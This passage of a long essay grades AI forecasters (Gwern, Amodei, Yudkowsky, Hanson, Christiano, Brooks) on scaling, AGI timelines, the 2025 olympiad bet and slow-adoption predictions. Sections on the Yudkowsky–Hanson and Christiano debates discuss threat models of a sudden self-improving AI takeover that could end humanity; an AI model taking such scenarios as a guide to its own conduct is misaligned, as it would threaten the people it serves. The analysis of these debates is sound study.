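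However, the curves predict loss, and nobody knew which abilities would appear at which loss. Gwern asked himself this in the essay and answered, "I don't know." *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, posted on LessWrong, tried to estimate this by extending GPT-3's results on individual benchmarks, and warned that such extrapolations become much less reliable the further they go. Gwern also made a rough forecast that models would beat many benchmarks by the time they had 10 trillion parameters.

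The scaling laws also needed correcting. In 2022 DeepMind found that Kaplan's group had recommended models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model that used the same amount of computing, because Chinchilla had trained on much more text. The result supported the scaling hypothesis, since more data still helped, but it meant that parameter count was a poor measure of progress.

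### What Gwern believed before GPT-3

In his essay, Gwern recognized early that scaling was working, but he had not predicted that it would. When he became interested in AI in 2004, he was "highly skeptical" of people who expected enough computing power to bring about human-level AI. In a 2024 conversation, published on his website as *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he recalled reading Moravec and Kurzweil in those years and finding their argument ludicrous. He thought algorithms required deep mathematical insight, which nobody could get by buying computers. He put AGI "well past like 2050" and wasn't sure he would live to see it.

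He changed his mind slowly. He thought AlexNet was impressive but possibly an isolated success. Over the following years he kept seeing datasets and models grow, and people apply the same kind of network to one problem after another. AlphaGo raised his expectations, but when reinforcement learning stalled outside games, he thought he had raised them too far. In 2019, GPT-2 made him wonder whether Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg had been right, and GPT-3 convinced him that they had.

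This is a recollection from 2024, and people tend to make their past views neater than they were. But the essay confirms the main points. In 2020 he admitted that he had long been sceptical and was surprised that the curves had not started to bend, and these admissions are credible because they make him look worse.

He still deserves credit for how quickly he saw what GPT-3 meant. A widely read reaction among machine-learning researchers was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Five months later, Gwern could find no other organization with a comparable model even a tenth of GPT-3's size. Anyone who took his essay seriously in 2020 learned where the field was going a year or two before most large laboratories acted on it.

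His claim that deep learning had been easy to predict is harder to accept, because he had read the right people for about fifteen years without believing them. It was hard to tell them apart from everyone else who had a confident theory.

### Which AGI dates are his

Most of the AGI dates in Gwern's writing are other people's forecasts, though he is sometimes credited with predicting AGI for the late 2020s. In the 2020 essay he mentions Legg's forecast of 2028 and the decades remaining in Moravec's. In 2022 he warned that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would put an end to "all those 2029 AGI forecasts", without saying that he shared them. In 2024 he called "the Anthropic timeline of 2028" a good starting point for planning his own work, because he would lose little by postponing projects if it proved wrong. He gave no probability for any of these dates.

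In the same interview he said that his expected date had moved about two years earlier every year since AlexNet. If it was 2052 in 2012, it would have been 2028 by 2024. So he probably thought the borrowed date was reasonable, but his recollection of his earlier dates is too imprecise to score.

Branwen made one calculation of his own, in a footnote to the 2020 essay. He guessed that a person's loss at predicting text would be about 0.86, half of GPT-3's. The formula implies that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's training compute to match that. If the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, somebody could build it in 2027. If budgets stayed modest and developers waited while the cost halved every 16 months, it would cost about a billion dollars in 2038. He called this irresponsible extrapolation. The dates are for a model that predicts text as well as a person, which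 is not quite AGI.

The 2027 date looks good now, but the reasoning behind it doesn't hold up well:

- The guess about human performance relied on a figure for which OpenAI had given no source. Because the curve is so flat, a target just 10% lower requires nine times as much computing.
- The 3.4-month trend had already broken. GPT-3 used only twice as much computing as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which appeared 31 months earlier. The trend implied an increase of more than 500-fold.
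- Some of the uncertainty in text is irreducible, since nobody can always guess the next word. DeepMind's 2022 fit had a floor of about 1.69 for its own text, and with a floor like that no amount of computing would bring the loss down to 0.86.

Computing power grew much more slowly than he assumed, but rapid improvements in algorithms largely offset this error. Crox put their combined growth at 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, a 2.2-million-fold increase takes just over six years, which gives a date of 2026.

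Other people who accepted the scaling hypothesis forecast very different dates for AGI. *My prediction of AGI in 2021-2023* (phylliidadev, 2023) looks back on a 2020 forecast that AGI was one to three years away. The blogger had relied on Gwern's point that testing a model can prove it has an ability but can't prove it lacks one. People kept announcing that GPT-3 couldn't do something, and then somebody would find a prompt that made it work. This was a good reason to distrust claims about what GPT-3 couldn't do, but it didn't show how much was still missing, and the forecast failed. Cotra also assumed in 2020 that larger training runs would lead to AGI, and her median forecast was in the early 2050s.

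### His forecasts for 2022 to 2024

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, posted in May 2022 for GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern listed what he expected over the next two years. He later added notes in brackets, many of them in 2025. Seven of the forecasts appear below, graded on Arb's scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right) by how things stood at the end of May 2024.

| Forecast | His later note | Situation in May 2024 | Grade |
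|---|---|---|---|
| Video is the next medium to "fall", though it could take a long time | None | OpenAI had shown minute-long clips from Sora but not released it | 1 |
| "At some point" someone will generate music | Suno and Udio did, and were sued | The public could use both | 2 |
| Deep learning finishes taking over tabular data | "Largely true" | Older methods still led on many datasets | 0 |
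| Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) remains the largest dense model | None | No developer had announced a larger one | 2 |
| No major progress in self-driving cars | None | Waymo sold about 50,000 driverless rides a week, but its rival Cruise had lost its Californian permit | 1 |
| "Perhaps math?" Automated proof "may be near a phase transition" | None; he thought the big surprise was ChatGPT | DeepMind's AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems | Not gradable |
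| Large firms are too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to models | "The most important wrong prediction" | Microsoft, Google and Meta had all released chatbots | 0 |

By Karnofsky's method, which leaves out ambiguous cases, Gwern was right on two out of four forecasts, or three out of five if the grader is generous about video. That is too few to judge his skill with much confidence, and a two-year forecast is much easier than the thirty-year ones that Karnofsky counted. Gwern also links to a review of the list posted on 4 October 2024 on Reddit's forum for research on scaling. Having someone else grade the list removes one source of bias, but readers of that forum are likely to sympathize with him.

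Whether the video forecast came true depends on what "fall" means. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, had predicted that a Hollywood-grade production would use generative AI for visual effects. In 2024 it counted this as a hit, citing work for Netflix and HBO. But artists can use AI for a few effects long before a model can produce convincing scenes from a description, so this is only weak support for Gwern's broader claim.

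Gwern's prediction about music clearly succeeded, but it was an easy one. He set no date within the two years, and OpenAI's Jukebox had already generated songs with singing in 2020. Audience growth was harder to foresee. In *Grading my 2024 AI predictions*, another forecaster marks a January 2024 prediction that a music app, probably Suno, would reach a million users by July as correct.

On tabular data (rows and columns, such as a bank's customer records), the evidence contradicts Gwern's note. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues compared neural networks with models built from decision trees on 45 datasets, and found that the tree-based models still did better on tables of about 10,000 rows. A neural network called TabPFN outperformed them on tables of up to that size, but its developers didn't publish that version until January 2025. Gwern was right that deep learning was gaining on tree-based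 models, but he claimed it would finish overtaking them, and it hadn't by the deadline. He has judged himself more leniently on this forecast than on the other six.

The parameter forecast holds only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. Developers have since built larger models that use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. The forecast also became harder to check. OpenAI revealed so little about GPT-4 that *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* could not grade several predictions about it. Gwern based his forecast on the Chinchilla result, which was then two months old, so it was a sensible reading of published research more than a daring guess.

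ChatGPT disproved the last forecast in the table within about six months. Gwern says he doesn't feel bad about it, because nobody, even inside OpenAI, foresaw how popular a slightly better model with a convenient website would be. That is a fair defence of failing to predict ChatGPT, but a weaker one of saying that large firms "will be" too terrified to release anything, since one popular product from a competitor was enough to change their minds.

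He understood the technology better than he understood how companies would react to it. In 2020 he had also wrongly thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would lead many organizations to change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'". By 2022 he was describing how DeepMind and Google had made scaling a priority.

Gwern ended the list by writing that most of the things his readers were imagining would happen over 10 to 20 years, but that most would not happen within two. This makes the list as a whole difficult to grade, because a reader can count almost any miss as one of the things he said would not happen within two years.

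### Sutskever and Amodei

Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet in 2012, expressed the idea in public well before Gwern did. In a conference talk in December 2014, he told researchers that if they trained a very big neural network on a big dataset, "success is guaranteed". At the time, he limited the claim to tasks that a person can do in a fraction of a second, such as recognizing a face, which would exclude proving a theorem. He forecast what would work but not when, and the forecast was very accurate for speech, images and translation.

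Gwern's essay quotes him explaining why others had missed it. He said the ideas already existed, but people lacked the data, the computing power and the "conviction" that combining them would work. By December 2024 he had become more cautious, telling another conference that training on ever more text would end because there is only one internet and developers had nearly used it up. So he seems to have been right about the method for a decade without holding the strong version of the hypothesis, that scale is enough for AGI.

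Amodei's best early public document is *AI and Compute*, which he and Danny Hernandez published at OpenAI in May 2018. They showed that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and argued that people should prepare for much more capable systems. Gwern took his doubling time from this work. The trend didn't last, but the document's publication date is certain, and anyone could criticize it when it appeared.

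People more often mention a private document by Amodei, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, he said he had written it in 2017 and still believed it. It covered robotics, game-playing and reasoning as well as language, and argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, lists seven, including computing power, the amount and quality of the data, and the length of training. Amodei compares the document to *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton's 2019 essay, which argued that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the long run.

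Amodei dates the document to 2017 and recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, but OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of an earlier OpenAI text model from April 2017, or he may have written the document a year later than he remembers. He reached this view before Gwern either way, but the year matters when comparing him with others who reached it around the same time.

He gave a slightly different account at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, saying that he and the colleagues who later founded Anthropic with him were among the first to recognize the scaling laws, in 2019 and 2020. The accounts are consistent if he had the general idea first and OpenAI measured it later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he said that nobody really knew why adding computing power makes a network intelligent.

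### What a research bet reveals

A private document that appears years later is weak evidence of foresight, even if it is genuine. Its author decides which documents to release, and people rarely publish memos in which they backed the wrong method. Researchers at a large laboratory write many memos, so somebody will usually have one that looks prophetic. A private forecaster also risks little, because nobody will remember a wrong forecast.

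An expensive experiment is better evidence of what a company believes because the company loses money if the experiment fails. Suppose an experiment costs *c*, would be worth *V* if it worked, and has a probability *p* of working. A company that cares only about the expected return will go ahead only if it thinks *pV* is greater than *c*, which means it thinks *p* is greater than *c/V*. If OpenAI thought that a successful GPT-3 would be worth $500 million, spending $5 million on the final training run shows that it gave success a probability of more than 1%.

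The larger the payoff, the lower the probability needed to justify a bet. A company that would earn a trillion dollars from AGI can rationally spend a billion on an idea that it thinks has a 0.2% chance of working. Gwern also pointed out that OpenAI had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind, which had Google's money, by using DeepMind's own methods. The bet shows that OpenAI took scaling seriously, but not that it was confident it would work.

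A failure to bet can be more informative when the bet is cheap. In 2020 Google and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people to build something like GPT-3, and $5 million was a trivial sum to them. A company that turns down a $5 million experiment with a $500 million prize thinks it has less than a 1% chance of working. Gwern concluded that Google and DeepMind didn't believe in the scaling hypothesis, though they could also have had other reasons, such as doubts about the value of the prize or internal rules about who could use the computers. Still, their failure to bet is better evidence of what they believed than anything they said after GPT-3 had succeeded.

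OpenAI and Amodei also made larger commitments than one training run. In 2019 OpenAI gave up being a pure non-profit and created a company that could take investment, largely to pay for computing. Amodei and some of his colleagues left at the end of 2020 to found Anthropic, which has depended on scaling ever since. People don't usually reorganize a company or give up senior jobs for an idea they think has a 1% chance of working, although Anthropic's founders had other motives too, including disagreements about safety.

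Bets of this kind are evidence about mechanism forecasts but provide very little evidence about dates, since a company that expected AGI in 2027 and one that expected it in 2040 could both have paid for GPT-3.

### Amodei's public predictions

Amodei has made many more dated predictions since he began running Anthropic. In his 2023 podcast interview, he said that a model that seemed like a well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. This prediction looks right or nearly right. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, judges talked to both a person and GPT-4.5 for five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. An hour is a harder test, and Amodei said only that it could happen, so a strict grader wouldn't give him full credit.

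In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In October, a month after the six months ran out, he said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. But those companies had adopted AI coding unusually early, and his original claim was about code in general, where AI's share was far below 90%. He also hadn't said whether to count every line a model produces or only those that end up in finished software. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as a miss, which is correct given how he worded it.

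Amodei was wrong about timing more than direction. According to the LessWrong commentary on his 2026 interview, AI progress has kept to within a year or two of the pace he expected, and coding has moved faster. He then overreacted to that progress, according to the same commentary, or at least overestimated how quickly programmers would adopt it. Both he and Gwern underestimated how much would depend on what organizations did with the technology, though Gwern expected companies to move more slowly than they did and Amodei expected them to move faster.

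Two larger predictions are still open. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Claude's part in the Riemann proof fits the first half of that description in one discipline, but matching prize winners in most disciplines is a much higher standard, and the forecast period is nearly over. Amodei also said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An interviewer opened with this prediction two months later, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2025). The deadline is 2030, but because Amodei said "could", he will be able to say that he was only describing a risk.

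His 2013 view of AI as a tool is the hardest to grade, because it combines several claims and Gwern only summarizes it. One claim was that networks would look things up in databases and then manipulate the results by transparent logical steps. That was wrong, because although chatbots can now search databases, the network doing the searching is as opaque as Yudkowsky feared.

Another was that it would be easy to confine them to answering questions. For a while this seemed reasonable, because early chatbots did little else. But Gwern argues that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who make plans and pursue goals, and can act on those plans once someone connects it to other software. OpenAI gave outside developers access to GPT-3 in mid-2020, and within weeks some of them had it operating a web browser. Developers could have kept their models as tools if all of them had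 wanted to. Amodei seems to have overlooked how useful agents would be to the people who were supposed to confine them, and his company now sells them.

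## Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano: a long dispute and one scored bet

Yudkowsky has been right so far that neural networks would be hard to understand. He claims credit for much more, largely because of a debate in late 2008 with Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's reading of AI history. They argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how suddenly AI would overtake people and whether one group would control it.

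### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky expected a small team to build an AI that could redesign itself. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next one, so it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks or less. He called this "FOOM". His main evidence was human evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, but only humans have been to the Moon. He concluded that a modest change in a mind's design could have enormous effects.

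Yudkowsky didn't expect the breakthrough to come from neural networks. He complained that their supporters hoped a network would think because it resembled a brain, although they couldn't explain how either one worked. He wanted researchers to find out what intelligence requires and then design for it. Gwern maintains that Yudkowsky's main objection concerned safety, but anyone who took Yudkowsky's advice in 2008 would still have avoided neural networks, which turned out to work.

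Hanson started from economic history. Growth had sped up greatly with farming and again with industry, and both times the gains spread widely because people traded and copied each other's ideas. He thought the next acceleration would probably come from brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Copies of these minds could do most of the world's work, and the economy might double every few weeks or months. He expected other kinds of AI to develop more slowly, as companies built many specialised tools and bought the ones they couldn't make from each other.

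Hanson also expected AI to rely on facts that people had written out for it. A commenter on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), a LessWrong post about Yudkowsky, quotes Hanson as saying that AI able to use Cyc, a database of common-sense facts entered by hand since 1984, would be feasible "well before" AI able to use ordinary human writing. The commenter also quotes him as calling it "pure fantasy" to get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

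| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does general ability come from? | One general design | Many specialised tools and a great deal of stored knowledge | Single networks trained on raw text do many different jobs |
| Does brain emulation come before other human-level AI? | No | Probably | Nobody is close to emulating a human brain |
| Who builds advanced AI? | Possibly a small team with modest computers | Many firms that trade with one another | A few large companies with huge data centres |
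| Does one project suddenly leave the rest behind? | Yes | No | Not so far |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw deep learning, but it contradicts Hanson's views more directly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on language models at OpenAI, compared the two in the comments on Jotto999's post. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly done better on how soon AI would matter and on whether its methods would be general. He was scathing about Hanson's later estimate that human-level AI was 300 years away. Hanson had asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had answered 5% in 20 years for reasoning by analogy. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 400 years in total. In 2022 Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles like those Mitchell had used in her research, and it got nine right.

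Christiano thought Hanson was closer to right about who would build AI, because AI projects already cost billions of dollars and progress depended more on scale and engineering than on clever ideas. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 at GPT-3, and that small software teams often beat large ones. Ten months later, OpenAI released GPT-4 and listed about 290 contributors. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, which he had already come to doubt.

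Yudkowsky had also argued that the distance from a village idiot to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds, so AI should cross it quickly. Christiano thought this prediction was faring badly, because in one field after another AI was taking years to go from mediocre to excellent human performance. Mathematics has since moved faster than he probably expected. GPT-3 could just about add three-digit numbers in 2020, and five years later language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is remarkably quick, but still far slower than FOOM.

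Nobody can settle the central question yet, because Yudkowsky expected the jump when AI could do AI research by itself. METR's findings at Anthropic are a first hint. AI has helped the company's models improve roughly twice as fast as before. The effect is large but gradual, and it required enormous amounts of computing.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed that later events had supported his views more than Hanson's. He also said that AlphaGo had surprised Hanson's side, even if they could explain afterwards why it fitted their view. One reader demanded a proper record, writing "Log score or it didn't happen", and complained that Yudkowsky's claims were too loose to check.

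Jotto999 made the same complaint at length in May 2022. Yudkowsky had been mocking the users of Metaculus, a website that scores people on the probabilities they publish, while publishing no forecasts there himself. Just after the users moved their expected date for a modest form of general AI several years closer, he wrote that he had spent his life watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". The date moved again a month later, after DeepMind presented Gato.

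Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had predicted this. In April he had asked what Metaculus would be forecasting in three years, which implied that its date would keep getting earlier. Another commenter, Eli Tyre, pointed out that if the date hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. The prediction was also easy, because the date moved so much. The date for Metaculus's main question about general AI was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 in September and 2038 some time later, so anyone who predicted a five-year change in either direction would have been right.

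The Metaculus users were not necessarily slow to see how capable AI had become, either. One of them moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026 because Gato combined game-playing and language in one system. The question required that combination, and he had doubted that anybody would bother to build it.

Kokotajlo defended Yudkowsky, recalling that most people around them in the early 2010s had thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away, if they thought it would matter at all. He said Yudkowsky had been closer to the truth. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had never literally claimed to have a great forecasting record. Jotto999 conceded this and changed "claimed" to "implied".

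The few scored results that readers could find are little evidence of how well Yudkowsky forecasts. A public register listed two bets, and he had lost both. One was at even odds. In the other he staked 1 against Gwern's 20, so the bet was worth taking if he thought he had a better than 1 in 21 chance of winning. If his chances were exactly what the odds implied, he would lose both bets 48% of the time. One reader also mentioned that Yudkowsky had bought shares on 23 March 2020, the day the market reached its low for the year, but luck could explain a single well-timed purchase.

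In June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a list of Yudkowsky's errors. Around 1999 Yudkowsky had expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity. In 2001 he thought his small team's AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also included Yudkowsky's confidence in 2008 that AI progress would be sudden, happen within one project and not need much computing power.

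Several readers thought it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by what he wrote at about 20. He had long since disowned everything he wrote before 2002 and told readers to treat it as the work of another person with the same name. Ignoring the early work is reasonable when assessing what he believes now, but it removes some of the clearest evidence of how often his confident predictions fail. In any case, he was 29 during the debate with Hanson and still defends much of what he said in it.

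One of Yudkowsky's defenders accused Jotto999 of a double standard for refusing to count Yudkowsky's informal successes and then sharing Garfinkel's list of informal failures. Jotto999 replied that if someone boasts about unscored predictions, it is fair to point out the ones that went wrong. That is a good reason to mention the failures, but neither list shows how often Yudkowsky is right, because Garfinkel was looking for errors and Yudkowsky was recalling successes.

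### Sudden or gradual progress

Christiano also expected AI to transform the world, but less abruptly. In 2018 he proposed a test. If progress is gradual, the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" version would be faster than any past growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky expected life to look fairly normal until AI suddenly became powerful enough to end it. They argued about this online in late 2021.

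GPT-3 didn't help them agree. Its loss stayed on OpenAI's smooth curve, which gives a loss of about 1.97 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 1.73 for the full 175-billion-parameter model, 12% lower. But the smaller model added three-digit numbers correctly less than 10% of the time, while the full model did so 80% of the time.

Both patterns can come from the same gradual improvement. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task in 12% of attempts (0.9²⁰), and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes it in 82%. Steady progress in accuracy per step therefore looks like something close to a leap on a graph of finished tasks.

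Christiano could therefore say that GPT-3 continued a trend, and that spending on AI had risen gradually too. Yudkowsky could say that nobody had worked out from the loss curve when a model would learn to add. He thought "there's always a smooth abstraction in hindsight", and that there would be one even when the world ended. Christiano answered that this should make it easy to find bets. If Yudkowsky expected more sudden changes than Christiano did, they could choose measures in advance, such as AI companies' profits or spending, and each give a probability that the trend would break.

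Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on a bet. Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions were about the last days before AI took over, when nobody could collect any winnings. Christiano offered to bet that there was at least a 25% chance of four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, but Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended first. They also discussed whether romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if that happened, and Yudkowsky leaned towards the chatbots, but they didn't bet on it.

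### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. They bet credit as forecasters rather than money, and Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, within the students' time limits. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%" that an AI would be able to do this by the end of 2025. After emailing him, Christiano treated this as exactly 16%.

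Christiano had competed at this level, and at first he thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate within days, after looking at old problems and medal thresholds and realising that a conventional theorem-proving program might do well in a lucky year. Computers can grind through many geometry problems and inequalities that people find hard. He mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, especially unusual ones in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and he put the chance of that at only 4%.

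A reader who had served on the jury of a similar contest warned him that one of the two events could happen without the other. He wrote that on a problem set like the one in 2015, a specialised program might score 35 points without being close to able to solve problem 6.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, enough for silver, though they took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five students managed. This didn't meet the conditions of Christiano's 4% forecast, partly because it took too long and partly because his rules treated problem 3 as the hardest whenever problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, and no AI solved problem 3.

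Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the bet, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. The system had to exist by 15 July, take no more than four and a half hours for each day's three problems, and get enough problems fully right. A company could not run a hundred systems and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the questions. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

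OpenAI announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later for a version of Gemini Deep Think. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), only Google had officially entered, and the olympiad certified its result. OpenAI relied on three former medallists instead of the official markers. Both models wrote ordinary prose proofs, and Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, notes that neither used Lean to check its work.

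The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the conditions, since students would do much better with more time, helpful hints or a team leader who submitted only their best attempts. Google had given its model some general hints and a collection of good solutions to earlier problems. Christiano's rules had already dealt with several of Tao's worries, though he would have to trust OpenAI's account of how it had run its model.

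Yudkowsky won the bet with Christiano. The Manifold question was to resolve as "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and a reader commented under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that it had resolved that way, "with Paul confirming". By then it no longer mattered whether the deadline was July or the end of the year.

The win was less clear on the question that interested Christiano most. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) points out that he was right about the hardest problem, since neither model solved problem 6. Problem 3, usually one of the two hardest, was also unusually easy that year, since more than 15% of the students solved it. With a more typical problem 3, the same models might well have missed gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth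 was much harder than anything AI had solved.

The kind of system that won gold was also surprising. Christiano had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a specialised theorem prover. Instead, two general language models did, and OpenAI said it had done very little work aimed at the olympiad. Yudkowsky hadn't predicted which kind of system would win, and he gets the same credit from the bet either way.

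Christiano had reviewed his forecast before the contest. He thought he had overestimated how hard the task was, partly because it was in his own field, and had kept his final number low because he wanted to be consistent with his first guess. But he attributed most of the gap to AI progress in mathematics, which had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

### How much the bet is worth

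The likelihood ratio compares the two forecasts by dividing Yudkowsky's probability for the actual result by Christiano's. Yudkowsky gave gold a probability of 0.16 and Christiano gave it 0.08, so the ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. This is one bit of evidence, because the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1.

If a reader thought beforehand that the two men were equally likely to have the better understanding of AI, her odds were 1 to 1. She updates them by multiplying by the likelihood ratio.

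| Result | Probability from Yudkowsky | Probability from Christiano | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new confidence in Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 2.00 | 67% |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 0.91 | 48% |

She should move from 50% to 67%, which leaves a one in three chance that Christiano is the better guide. If no AI had won, she would barely have moved, and Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because both men thought failure was likely.

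Winning the bet also doesn't mean Yudkowsky made a good forecast. His Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer than Christiano's, but he too thought gold was unlikely.

To be 95% confident in one of them, the reader needs odds of 19 to 1, or about 4.2 bits. Five wins like this one would be enough, since they would give odds of 2⁵, or 32 to 1. But even if 16% is the correct probability every time, all five events will happen only about once in 9,500 tries.

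Most bets at these odds will end with nothing happening, and each of those takes back some of Yudkowsky's credit. If his probabilities are right, the average gain per bet is

0.16 × log₂(0.16/0.08) + 0.84 × log₂(0.84/0.92) ≈ 0.05 bits

At that rate she would need about 85 bets to collect 4.2 bits. If Christiano's probabilities are right, each bet would add an average of about 0.04 bits in his favour, and she would need more than 100. The bets would also have to be on unrelated questions, since ten bets on school mathematics would mostly repeat the same evidence.

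Bets closer to even odds are much more informative. If one man said 67% and the other 33%, each bet would yield a third of a bit on average, and about 13 bets would be enough. Christiano wished his own position had been closer to 50%, and he regretted that they had found only one usable disagreement.

The bet may provide less than one bit of evidence. Christiano had suggested that someone who trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight, but a commenter thought 1.05 times was more reasonable, because neither man had spent long on the question. That would raise Yudkowsky's share of the weight only from 50% to about 51%. Christiano largely agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. He had never worked on automated theorem proving and thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about that field. The bet was weak evidence about whether trends usually continue, since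 there was hardly a trend to extend.

He did think that a gold medal should change his mind about AI itself. In 2022 he wrote that it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That is also one bit, since the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3. He thought it might also raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a win would suggest that progress depended more on where people put their engineering effort than on slow, steady scaling.

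## Forecasts of slower progress: Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected AI to transform the world but disagreed about how suddenly. Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have argued for years that the enthusiasts were wrong about the dates, the method, or both. They have often underestimated what neural networks would learn to do, but their forecasts of slow adoption have been much more accurate.

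### Brooks's dated scorecard

Brooks is a roboticist who began research in AI in 1976 and has founded several robot companies. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) explains that he was forecasting how fast research, hype and large-scale use would move, rather than what anyone would invent.

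He uses three labels:

- NET ("no earlier than"): it will not happen before the stated year
- BY: it will happen by the stated year
- NIML ("not in my lifetime"): it will not happen before 2050

Brooks has never changed the original wording or dates of his predictions. He also tries to stay within subjects he knows. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then trading at around $13,000, would fall to $200, but he left that prediction out because he had no expertise in Bitcoin.

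In July 2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven predictions ahead of their dates, which left 19 open. These are his main predictions about AI and self-driving cars, with the position at that review:

| Prediction | Date | Situation in July 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis go anywhere within part of a major US city | NET 2032 | Waymo has offered this in San Francisco since 2024, with remote human help | Too pessimistic |
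| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned ten for 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Language models took off in 2023, but they are deep learning | Partly right |
| A chatbot with long-term context that avoids obvious patterns | Lab 2023, in use 2025 | Chatbots are fluent, but Brooks finds their memory too limited | Near miss |
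| Lab demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | NET 2026 | None | Right |
| A robot in use that carries parcels from the van through the front door | NET 2028 | No convincing demonstration | Almost certainly right |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one kind | Almost certainly right |

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction can fail only if the event happens too soon, which makes it easier to get right than a date. In 2018 Brooks wrote that no motorway lane for driverless cars to travel fast and close together would exist before 2024. He counted this as settled once 2023 had ended without one, although nobody was planning to build one. The prediction would have been right whether he expected the lane in 2024 or never. Brooks recognizes the problem, and says he was a little too optimistic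 overall.

But his dates were bold for their time. He has kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none has come true.

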